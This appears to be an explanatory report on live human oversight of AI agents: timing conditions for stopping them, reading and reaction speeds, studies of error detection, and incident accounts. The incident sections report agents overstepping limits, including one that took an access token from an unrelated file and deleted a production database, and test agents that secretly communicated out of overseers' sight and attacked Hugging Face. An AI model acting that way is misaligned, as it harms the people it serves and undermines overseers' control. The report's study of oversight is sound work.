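# Live human intervention as oversight of fast AI agents

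## What must happen for a person watching an agent to stop it in time?

Live human intervention is oversight in which a person watches an automated system while it runs and can interrupt it. Operators of aircraft, power stations and factories have worked this way for decades. Many people now supervise AI agents the same way. They give an agent a task, follow its work on a screen and keep a stop button within reach. This prevents harm only if the person presses the button and it takes effect before the damage is complete.

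In each of two invented examples, a person is watching an agent work. In the first, a company asks the agent to free up space on a test server. The agent finds a storage volume that looks unused and deletes it with one command. The volume holds the live customer database and its backups, and two seconds later both are gone. In the second, a company asks the agent to send renewal notices to 300 customers. The agent has taken the price from the wrong column of a spreadsheet, so every notice quotes a wrong price. It sends one e-mail every ten seconds, so the full list would take fifty minutes.

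*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that takes in information from its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals that a user has specified. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent more mechanically, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. The two definitions are compatible. A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, a program around the model reads that text, carries out any request to use a tool and hands the result back. Each request, known as a tool call, specifies a tool (a shell, a mail service) and the details (the command to run, the address and the message). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes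 or needs a person's input. In the first run, all the harm comes from one tool call, while in the second it is spread across 300.

The watcher typically sees a scrolling record of this cycle, with a sentence or two about the next step, the call and its details, and the output. Products differ in how much they show. The delete command is one line among hundreds and looks much like the harmless clean-up commands above it. A watcher can't recognize a wrong price without knowing the right one. When an agent hands parts of its task to other agents working in parallel, the watcher no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow.

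### Before, during and after

A person can also oversee an agent without watching it run. Under approval, the agent must wait for a person's consent before taking the next action. In a review, a person checks what the agent did after it finishes. Live oversight falls between the two, and many products combine these methods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval for each action by default, but it also has a setting in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can then interrupt at any point.

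Of the three cases, only live oversight requires the person to act faster than the agent. At an approval gate, the agent does nothing until the person answers, so a slow reader only causes delay. Review comes too late to prevent an action, so it depends on being able to undo it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law paper, points out that this may be impossible where actions are consequential and irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in a large sample from its customers appeared irreversible. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, and at that rate a thousand calls would still include about eight that nobody can undo.

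Users rely more on stopping the agent in time as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code auto-approved all its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and concludes that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". That shift is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were in such a position. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%), and neither figure counts harms prevented.

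### The time condition

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) characterises an intervention as unplanned human control that is effective only within a certain time slot. For an agent that slot is the time to harm: the time from the first sign a watcher could see to the moment the damage can no longer be prevented. Against it stands everything that has to happen on the human side and in the machinery behind the button. The condition for a successful stop is then

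noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + stop latency < time to harm

where stop latency is the time from the stop command until the agent's effects on the world have ceased. The first four terms are a familiar sequence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives it as detect, understand, decide, intervene, with the proviso that the activities may overlap and that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation. So the sum is a worst case for a person who works through the steps in order. Someone who hits the button at the first oddity saves the time for understanding, and pays for it by stopping a good many runs that were fine.

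Measuring the time to harm requires defining both its start and its end. The end can be set with a rule from *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on automatic safety checks for agents, which places harm at the earliest agent action that irreversibly changes external state, leaks or delivers harmful content, or otherwise realises the harm. The start is harder to define. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses an "intervention window", which opens at the first action that the user's authorization no longer explains and closes at the action that commits the violation. The window was developed for an automatic guardrail on a phone, but the idea also applies to a person watching an agent. In the paper's example, a user authorises a money transfer. The agent reads the payee's number in a chat message at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6, presses Send at step 8 and moves the money by pressing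 Confirm at step 9. The window runs from step 6 to step 9. If each step took five seconds (an assumption), a watcher would have fifteen seconds to intervene and would have to remember a number shown four steps before the window opened. The watcher also might not know how long the window was, because Send completes the operation in some apps and only opens a confirmation in others.

The numbers for the two runs are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the watcher needs 4 seconds to notice, 10 to understand, 4 to decide and 2 to reach the button, and the stop latency is 5 seconds. The intervention time is then 25 seconds. In the first run, if the delete command is the first sign of trouble, the time to harm is 2 seconds, so the watcher cannot stop it in time. If the agent had written 8 seconds before the command that it was about to remove an unused volume, the time to harm would be 10 seconds,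 which is still far too short. Even a watcher who skipped understanding and deciding would need 11 seconds to notice, reach the button and wait for the stop to take effect.

The same person, with the same 25 seconds, does rather well in the e-mail run. If the first wrong notice goes out the moment it appears on the screen, the agent sends three notices, at 0, 10 and 20 seconds, before it stops, and the other 297 are not sent.

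### Looking, recognising, being quick enough

So far the watcher has been looking at the screen and has grasped that something was wrong. Real watchers often do neither, and for them the condition is better put as a product of three chances:

chance of prevention = chance of looking × chance of recognising the problem × chance of being quick enough

Each factor presupposes the one before it: the second is the chance of recognising the problem given that the person is looking, and the third the chance of being quick enough given that they recognise it. (If one multiplied three unconditional figures instead, the result would generally be wrong, because a person with ten seconds recognises less than a person with ten minutes.)

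A watcher in the first run who has other work to do might have a 50% chance of looking when the first sign appears, a 60% chance of recognising it, and a 5% chance of acting quickly enough. Multiplied together, these give a 1.5% chance of preventing the loss. Perfect attention would double that to 3%. Perfect attention and recognition together would raise it only to 5%, because a product of chances can't exceed its smallest factor. More training and stricter instructions to pay attention are therefore close to useless here. If something stretched the time to harm to a minute, raising the chance of acting quickly enough to 90%, the same watcher would prevent the loss 27% of the time, and only then would it be worth working on attention.

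The second factor is easy to overlook because a person who is present and paying attention seems to meet the requirement. Extra time does not help a watcher who is already satisfied that nothing is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault.

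Nuclear safety analysts use a closely related calculation. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study how to determine the probability that an operator needs more time for a task than is available before undesired consequences occur. NRC slides on the method list insufficient time and cognitive error as separate elements of the chance of human failure, much as the product above separates speed from recognition. The slides treat the time required and the time available as uncertain quantities, each with a distribution. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from the same laboratory, explains that single figures can mask the risk that comes from variability, for instance among crews. Suppose half of all interventions take 15 seconds, a quarter take 25 and a quarter take 45. If harm occurs after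 30 seconds, the average of 25 seconds appears to meet the condition, but a quarter of interventions come too late.

### Single-step and accumulating harm

The same watcher with the same button fails in one run and mostly succeeds in the other because the harm occurs differently. Deleting the volume is single-step harm, meaning that one action causes all of it. The wrong notices are accumulating harm, which grows with each of many actions. Wang and colleagues record real cases of both, including a coding agent that deleted a production database in roughly nine seconds and another agent that kept deleting emails from an inbox while its user tried to stop it.

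Accumulating harm is a series of single-step harms, each with its own deadline. Nobody can unsend a notice, and the watcher is as helpless to stop the first one as in the deletion run. But the second notice leaves ten seconds later, the third after twenty, and the hundredth after sixteen and a half minutes. A person who takes 25 seconds to intervene is too late for the first three notices but stops all the rest. One who takes five minutes misses about thirty and still spares nine tenths of the customers. So the useful question for single-step harm is whether the stop comes in time, and for accumulating harm it is how much harm a stop at a given moment prevents.

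The watcher's chance of success is also higher. If saving nine tenths of the customers counts as success, the watcher has five minutes to stop the agent. A half-attentive watcher might have a 0.9 chance of glancing at the screen in the first four. If the chance of recognizing the problem is still 0.6, and the chance that the remaining minute is enough to stop the agent is 0.95, the overall chance of success is about 51%, compared with 1.5% for the deletion.

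The watcher's 300 opportunities to spot the wrong price don't justify raising the recognition figure as well, because they aren't independent. If each notice offered an independent one-in-ten chance, the watcher would almost certainly catch the error within the first few dozen. Repetition helps when attention wanders, but it does very little when the watcher doesn't know the right price. That watcher will pass the three hundredth notice for the same reason as the first.

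Harm also doesn't necessarily accumulate evenly when an agent acts slowly. If the agent were mailing out confidential files and sent the most damaging ones first, the run would look like the second case but behave like the first.

### Published conditions for effective oversight

Research on what makes human oversight effective mostly leaves out time limits. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions the person must meet. They need causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when), self-control, and fitting intentions for the role. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions. By that reasoning, even a working stop button is a pseudo-option in the deletion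 run, because pressing it doesn't change the outcome. The paper also argues that the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility. A watcher who lacks causal power can't be blamed for the lost database on that basis.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective. They distinguish at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, developers, for example, study the system's behaviour in aggregate and redesign or retrain it. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and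 contractual duties. Live oversight of an agent belongs to the first layer. In every layer, people repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

On this account, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervention has two further preconditions. Oversight capability means that the person has the authority, skill, willingness and understanding of the situation to act. Intervention feasibility means that an action is available in the present circumstances, applies to the case and addresses the risk. The person watching the deletion run might be fully capable, as a senior engineer with full permissions who wants to save the database, but intervention is not feasible.

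Gaube and colleagues discuss time in scattered places in their framework. Under cue availability, they mention that the latency between a cue and a potential failure constrains timely intervention, and they list time sensitivity among the factors that shape feasibility. They don't add up the delays and compare the total with a deadline. Their example of real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting errors in an AI-generated report for a particular patient. If the report waits for the correction, this is closer to an approval gate than to intervening while an agent keeps running. They write that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which might need containment and guardrails set up before deployment.

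## How fast do agents act, and how fast can a person read and react?

A rough calculation suggests that nobody can follow an agent by reading what it writes. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token of English prose averages about three quarters of a word. An agent that produces 100 tokens a second therefore writes 4,500 words a minute. An adult reads about 238 words a minute, so the agent writes roughly 19 times as fast as a person reads. Ten such agents working in parallel write about 190 times as fast as one person reads.

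The arithmetic is right, but in practice agents pause between stretches of writing, and a watcher doesn't have to read everything they write.

### Measured agent speeds

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of their own everyday work with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs cover 43 developers, 4,265 sessions and about 430,000 tool calls between September 2025 and June 2026. At the median step, Claude produced 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9. These figures include the pause before the model starts to write; without it, the median for Codex was 61.3. Logs of ordinary use are a better guide here than a provider's advertised peak speed, although these logs come from research programmers and don't cover models released after June 2026.

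Agents also spend much of their time running tools instead of writing. Tools took up about 60% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's final answer. The logs contain 186.9 million output tokens over 2,783 hours of total response time, an average of only 18.7 tokens a second, or about 840 words a minute. Some of those tokens are reasoning, which the logs store only in encrypted form. Reasoning made up 41% of Codex's tokens. If Claude's share is similar, and if watchers don't see the reasoning either, they have about 500 words a minute to read.

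| | Words a minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| The example, at 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 19 |
| Claude, median step | 2,100 | 9 |
| Codex, median step | 1,500 | 6 |
| Both, averaged over the whole response time | 840 | 3.5 |
| The same, without reasoning (estimate) | 500 | 2 |

The conversion to words is rough, because code and file paths use more tokens per word than prose. Still, the measured gap between how fast agents write and how fast people read is several times smaller than the example suggests.

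The gap shrinks further if the watcher reads only the tool calls. The average request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, or about 2.5 calls a minute. That leaves 24 seconds for each call, long enough to read 95 words. Most shell commands are shorter than that, but long file edits are not.

But calls don't arrive evenly. Zhu and colleagues found that calls lasting more than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of all tool time. At the median step, the model wrote for 4.9 seconds and the tool ran for a tenth of a second. Between the long waits, a new step therefore begins roughly every five seconds, enough time for a person to read about 20 words. Even someone who can read every call may not finish reading it before it has run, because 70% of Claude's calls finished in under a second. If a delete command runs that quickly, a person who starts reading when it begins will have read three or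 four words by the time it's done.

The figure of ten parallel agents in the example is an assumption. At the average rate, they would together make 25 calls a minute, leaving the person watching 2.4 seconds to read and react to each one.

### Reading and pressing the button

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies of 18,573 participants in total and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. People reading English as a second language are slower. Shell commands are denser than the prose in these studies, so 238 is probably too high for someone watching an agent.

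A watcher might try to keep up by skimming or scanning. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning, in which the reader looks for particular words, at 650. Brysbaert finds evidence for a difference between reading and scanning, but not for the other separate speeds Carver proposed. Scanning would bring a watcher close to the 840 words a minute in the logs, but it works only for someone who knows which words to look for, so a person scanning for "delete" would miss a wrong price.

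Showing the watcher more of the agent's reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which long reasoning traces made people perform worse and judge their own performance poorly.

Pressing the button is much quicker than reading. In the simplest laboratory task, a person waits for one signal and makes one response, which takes about a fifth of a second. With several possible signals, each calling for a different response, people take longer. William Hick measured this in 1952 by having participants press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, with up to ten lamps. Ray Hyman extended the result a year later by also varying how often each signal came up. Both found that reaction time rises in a straight line with the amount of information in the signal. For n equally likely signals, the Hick–Hyman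 law is

reaction time = a + b × log2(n + 1)

where a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task. Round values of a = 0.1 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds give 0.25 seconds for a single signal. A watcher who must choose between pausing the agent, ending its run and revoking its access has three possible responses. Since log2(4) is 2, the reaction time is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 seconds. Seven options would take 0.55 seconds.

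Moving a mouse to the button takes a little longer. By Fitts's law, the time grows with the logarithm of twice the distance divided by the width of the target. For a button 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away, the logarithm is log2(16), or 4, and with the same two constants the movement takes 0.7 seconds. Choosing and clicking together then take 1.1 seconds, which is within the 2 seconds allowed for reaching the button in the earlier example.

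These laws apply to people who already know what each signal means. In Hick's experiment, participants knew exactly which key to press when a lamp lit. The right response to an agent's output is rarely that clear, and working out whether a command is a mistake is a different task from reacting to a lamp.

### Long watches

Both laws also assume that the person is paying attention. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators who missed signals on long watches. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step every second on a blank dial. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed roughly 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and later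 researchers have reproduced it with many other displays and in tasks as short as twelve minutes.

Researchers disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard mental work, which uses up attention faster than a person can restore it. Robertson, Manly and others have argued nearly the opposite, that the task is so monotonous that people slip into responding without thinking. Watchers who rarely see a signal may also come to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections, so part of the decline may not be a loss of perception. The cause affects the choice of remedy, since rest breaks suit an exhausted watcher but would do little for a bored one.

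It's unclear how far this carries over to watching agents. Half the requests in the logs of Zhu and colleagues finished within 38 seconds, and only 1% took longer than 44 minutes. Few single runs therefore last long enough for a classic vigilance decrement, although a person may watch many runs in a day. The signals are also much rarer than in Mackworth's study, where participants saw one every two and a half minutes on average. If 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers, then an agent making 2.5 calls a minute makes one irreversible call about every 50 minutes. Most of those will be what the user wanted, so harmful ones will be rarer still.

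Mackworth's participants also had to stay in front of the dial, while people who use agents often walk away. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI described how they work. One gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back to inspect the result. Another watched YouTube while Codex ran. Several didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. The vigilance decrement is a secondary problem for users who aren't watching the agent.

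### Finding the error

Suppose the person is looking and has time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors in the trace of a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser much as a person would. The trace lists the agent's steps and its stated reasons, with screenshots.

In a controlled experiment, 12 employees of a large technology firm each judged whether the answers from eight finished runs were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the ordinary trace for four runs and a new display for the other four. The new display also listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants could search the web freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

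Participants judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the ordinary trace, taking 233 seconds on average, and 77.1% with the new display, taking 221 seconds. With 12 participants, a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance. The display had a clearer effect on confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer, with an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary trace.

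Overall accuracy makes these results look better than they are, because a person who accepted every answer would score 50%. With the new display, participants accepted every correct answer, so all their mistakes were missed errors. Based on the published percentages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers. They had several minutes for each answer, and nothing was happening while they checked it.

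An earlier study by the same researchers suggests why. Another 12 people, most of whom already knew the system, reviewed finished runs using one of three types of summary. When the answer was wrong, those who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps judged correctly 39% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw a checklist of requirements. The comparison is rough because each type of summary was used with different tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. That's worrying for live oversight, because a person watching live sees mostly the process.

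Programmers did no better with code. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a controlled study of 36 people, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code violated a requirement but still passed the checks that participants had to run. The introduction had warned participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% and self-described beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

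Time spent on a task was a much better indicator of whether participants caught the defect than their confidence was. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that gap is presumably time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so 10.8 minutes overstates the time needed to recognize it. In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

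People readily identified defects that made the checks fail with a comment about the problem. These failures may have made them more careful for a short while. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and come from a few orderings of the tasks. Over the whole experiment, people who had already seen a visible failure caught 40% of silent defects, compared with 39% for those who hadn't.

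### Watching agents live

In both experiments, people checked finished work. Research on automated driving measures live intervention, timing how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request. Studies of people watching agents have so far focused more on when and why people step in than on how quickly.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people oversee agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than their ability to correct one once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong gain in successful interventions. Interviews and comments suggested that people needed to recognise a risky moment as one that called for their judgement, as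 well as have the controls to intervene. These findings are consistent with the results from finished work, but here people oversaw the agent while it was running.

Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed chances to correct the agent. Twelve people each ran three tasks at once and could watch the browser, take it over or read the trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants caught this, one after a question from the system and the other by happening to watch at the right moment. In another task, a participant read in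 the log that the agent had added three items to an online food order and believed it, although the browser showed two.

People do interrupt agents, often for good reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users stepping in when the agent clicked the wrong element, acted too early, repeated steps without making progress or ignored a stated price limit. Users who know what they asked for can see all of these errors on the screen. A list of interventions leaves out the errors nobody recognised, so it makes live watching look more effective than it is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports that 17 experienced developers used real-time monitoring alongside advance restrictions, joint planning and later review, but these interviews don't measure how much harm those practices prevent.

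*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a "watch mode" in which people could observe, approve or veto an agent's actions on manipulative web pages. Approval gives the person time to think, but frequent requests cause fatigue. Time also doesn't make up for lost skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events where oversight matters most.

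### Where the intervention time goes

When an error isn't obvious, understanding it takes up most of the intervention time. Choosing a response and clicking takes about a second, and reading a twelve-word command takes about three. Participants in the trace experiment took nearly four minutes to decide whether the agent's work was right. That is an upper estimate for a live watcher, because it includes noticing and deciding as well as understanding, and because participants were judging a whole run rather than a single action. Even a quarter of that time would be much longer than reading the command and responding take together.

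How quickly a person can react depends partly on the information they see. A programmer can often see what is wrong almost at once from a failed check with a comment, and an engineer might react as quickly to a delete command that names a customer database.

The earlier example of 300 renewal notices allowed the watcher 18 seconds to notice, understand and decide. With the new display, participants in the trace experiment took 230 seconds on average when they caught an error. Adding 2 seconds to act and 5 for the agent to stop gives 237 seconds, by which time 24 notices have gone out instead of three, which is tolerable. But the same participants missed 11 of 24 errors, and if a watcher misses this one, all 300 notices go out. If these rates applied, the average loss would be about 150 notices, and watchers who never pressed the button would account for more than 90% of it. Making the button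 a second faster would save at most one notice.

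## What do incidents with AI agents show about stopping them in time?

In the trace experiments, people had minutes to find an error, and the agent had already finished. In incidents outside the laboratory, people have had anywhere from no time to several days to act. To judge whether a person could have stopped the agent, it helps to know what there was to see, how long it was visible, who was watching, what ended the incident and what would have prevented it. Published accounts are weakest on who was watching. People who lose their data describe the command that destroyed it in detail but seldom mention whether they were looking at the screen.

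### One call to Railway

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database, in the incident that Wang and colleagues recorded. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion required an access token, so the agent took one from a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single request.

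The request, which Crane published, contains Railway's address, the token and an instruction to delete the volume whose identifier begins 3d2c42fb. It doesn't include the word "production" or the name of the database, so someone who read the whole line in time would still have had to know which volume the identifier referred to. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but a person reading the request could easily have made the same guess.

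A person watching the agent could not have used the nine seconds to stop the deletion, because it ran on Railway's servers once the agent had sent the request. Pressing stop after two seconds would have halted a program that was waiting for a reply, and the volume would still have been deleted. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that a delete request sent this way took effect immediately and that the sender couldn't undo it.

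Any chance to intervene came before the call. The staging task gave the agent no reason to search an unrelated file for credentials, so by the rule in *MobileGrail* the intervention window opened with that search. Crane gives no times for the search. If the agent took a new step about every five seconds, as the agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs did between long waits, a watcher might have had ten or fifteen seconds, less than the 25-second intervention time in the earlier example. Crane doesn't say whether anyone had the agent's output on a screen. He discovered the loss quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but that was far too late to prevent it.

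Accounts of how much PocketOS lost differ mainly because they date from different days, and the three-month loss in many retellings is out of date. On the Saturday, Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted along with the volume and that the company was running on the newest recoverable copy, which was three months old. Rental firms had customers at the counter that morning and no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a later post by Crane announcing that Railway has recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with "all their data". Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

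Recovery also took longer than the reported 30 minutes. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) attributes that figure to both Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, but they count from when the two men got in touch about it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. According to the later accounts, the remaining harm was an outage of more than a day and a weekend spent rebuilding bookings from payment records and e-mails.

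Whether the PocketOS deletion could be reversed depended on whether Railway had kept a snapshot, which no one watching the agent could see. Railway keeps one when a whole volume is deleted, as the agent at PocketOS had done. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had wiped a database's contents from inside the database asked for the same rescue and was told that the two scenarios were very different, so a command that looks less drastic may do more lasting damage.

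Several safeguards would have prevented the loss without anyone having to react quickly. One is a token that couldn't delete volumes. Crane had created the token involved to manage web domains, and writes that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the setup steps didn't make the choice obvious. Another safeguard is a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, which Crane now demands of hosting companies. A third is a delay. Railway already delayed deletions made from its dashboard by 48 hours, and has since done the same for requests like the agent's. The agent's written instructions didn't prevent the loss, although they told it not to run destructive commands unless asked.

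### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The second case rests on one developer's claim, posted on Reddit in September 2026, that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports it as an allegation, and the post has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly, but the eleventh involved replacing an old test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another place on the disk, and these pointed to the live files.

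The agent wrote its own clean-up script. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, adds that the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but that this didn't cover junctions. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. It removed 55,550 files in total, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy. According to the developer's logs, this took 103 seconds.

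Unlike the harm from the PocketOS call, this harm accumulated, at an average of about 540 files a second. If the script deleted live files at a steady rate, stopping it halfway would have saved about 24,000 of them. Someone who noticed the problem immediately and took 25 seconds to intervene would have saved about 36,500.

But it's hard to say what that watcher would have seen at first. The developer had asked for a new test copy, and deleting the old one was part of the job. Someone who read the script would have found a precaution against exactly this kind of accident. The first visible sign of trouble may have been that a small clean-up was taking so long. Suppose a watcher became suspicious after 15 seconds and then needed the usual 25. Even then, nearly 30,000 live files would have survived.

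The order of deletion could make this estimate wrong. The script also destroyed the contents and history stored in the project's local Git repository, which programmers use to restore earlier versions of files. Losing these is closer to single-step harm, because it removes the means of repairing the rest. In this case, though, the repository wouldn't have saved much, since its surviving index listed 7,221 files, or about 15% of the number lost.

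None of the reports mention the developer watching. The agent reported the damage, with the words "stop and read this", only after the script had run to the end. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* points out that Claude Code's undo covers changes made with its own editing tools but not deletions by shell command. A copy of the project on another machine, or a test copy without pointers to live data, would have reduced the incident to an inconvenience.

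### Nobody at the screen

In other cases, how long a person has to intervene hardly matters, because the person has left. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he returned from lunch to a message saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. He recovered the files from copies in Dropbox. Baude could not have stopped the deletion while he was away, and few people would stay to watch an agent renumber pages.

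A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, may have had far more time. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes the agent as writing that a delete command had been running for more than sixteen minutes and had removed all of an application's source code. If so, the user had time to read the command, look up what it did and stop it. But the agent's message is the only evidence for the sixteen minutes, and the files may have been deleted in the first few seconds.

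A Swedish case from October 2026 is too poorly documented to classify. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* repeats a claim by the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent with access to a production company's server deleted the finished edit of a reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, blames human factors and a failed backup but has not ruled out that AI played a part. The raw footage survived, and TV4 has moved the premiere from November to 2027. No one has published what the agent's task was, how long the deletion took or whether anyone could have seen it happening.

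### Days without a stop at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, lasted long enough for people to read, think and act. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on interrupting AI systems, summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board of their own. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems.

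OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's security team and agents detected and stopped it without knowing its source, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source and moved to contain them. The attack lasted thousands of times longer than the 25 seconds in the earlier example, so slow human reactions can't explain why OpenAI didn't stop it.

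Hugging Face detected the attack and could shut the intruders out of its own systems, but it couldn't end the test that had produced them. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time but didn't realize until nine days after the attack began that its own agents were responsible. A faster stop button or a more alert operator at Hugging Face would not have shortened that delay.

The agents weren't supposed to be in contact at all, so their first message was already a reason to halt the test, whatever it was about. The first connection to the open internet was another. With an alarm on either event, a person could have stepped in without following the whole conversation, which was too fast for anyone to keep up with, at 70,000 messages over three days, or about 16 a minute on average. The person also wouldn't have needed to judge what the agents were trying to do, which was apparently difficult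 even in hindsight. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

Railway was itself the target of an intrusion in October 2026 and took 26 hours to contain it, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. But outside attackers carried out that intrusion, and nobody at Railway was supervising the agents they used.

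### Which condition failed first

| Case | Time in which a stop could have helped | Known watcher | What ended it | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Perhaps seconds before the call, none after it | Not reported | The deletion was complete | Speed |
| 48,218 files (developer's claim) | Up to 103 seconds | Not reported | The script finished | Visibility |
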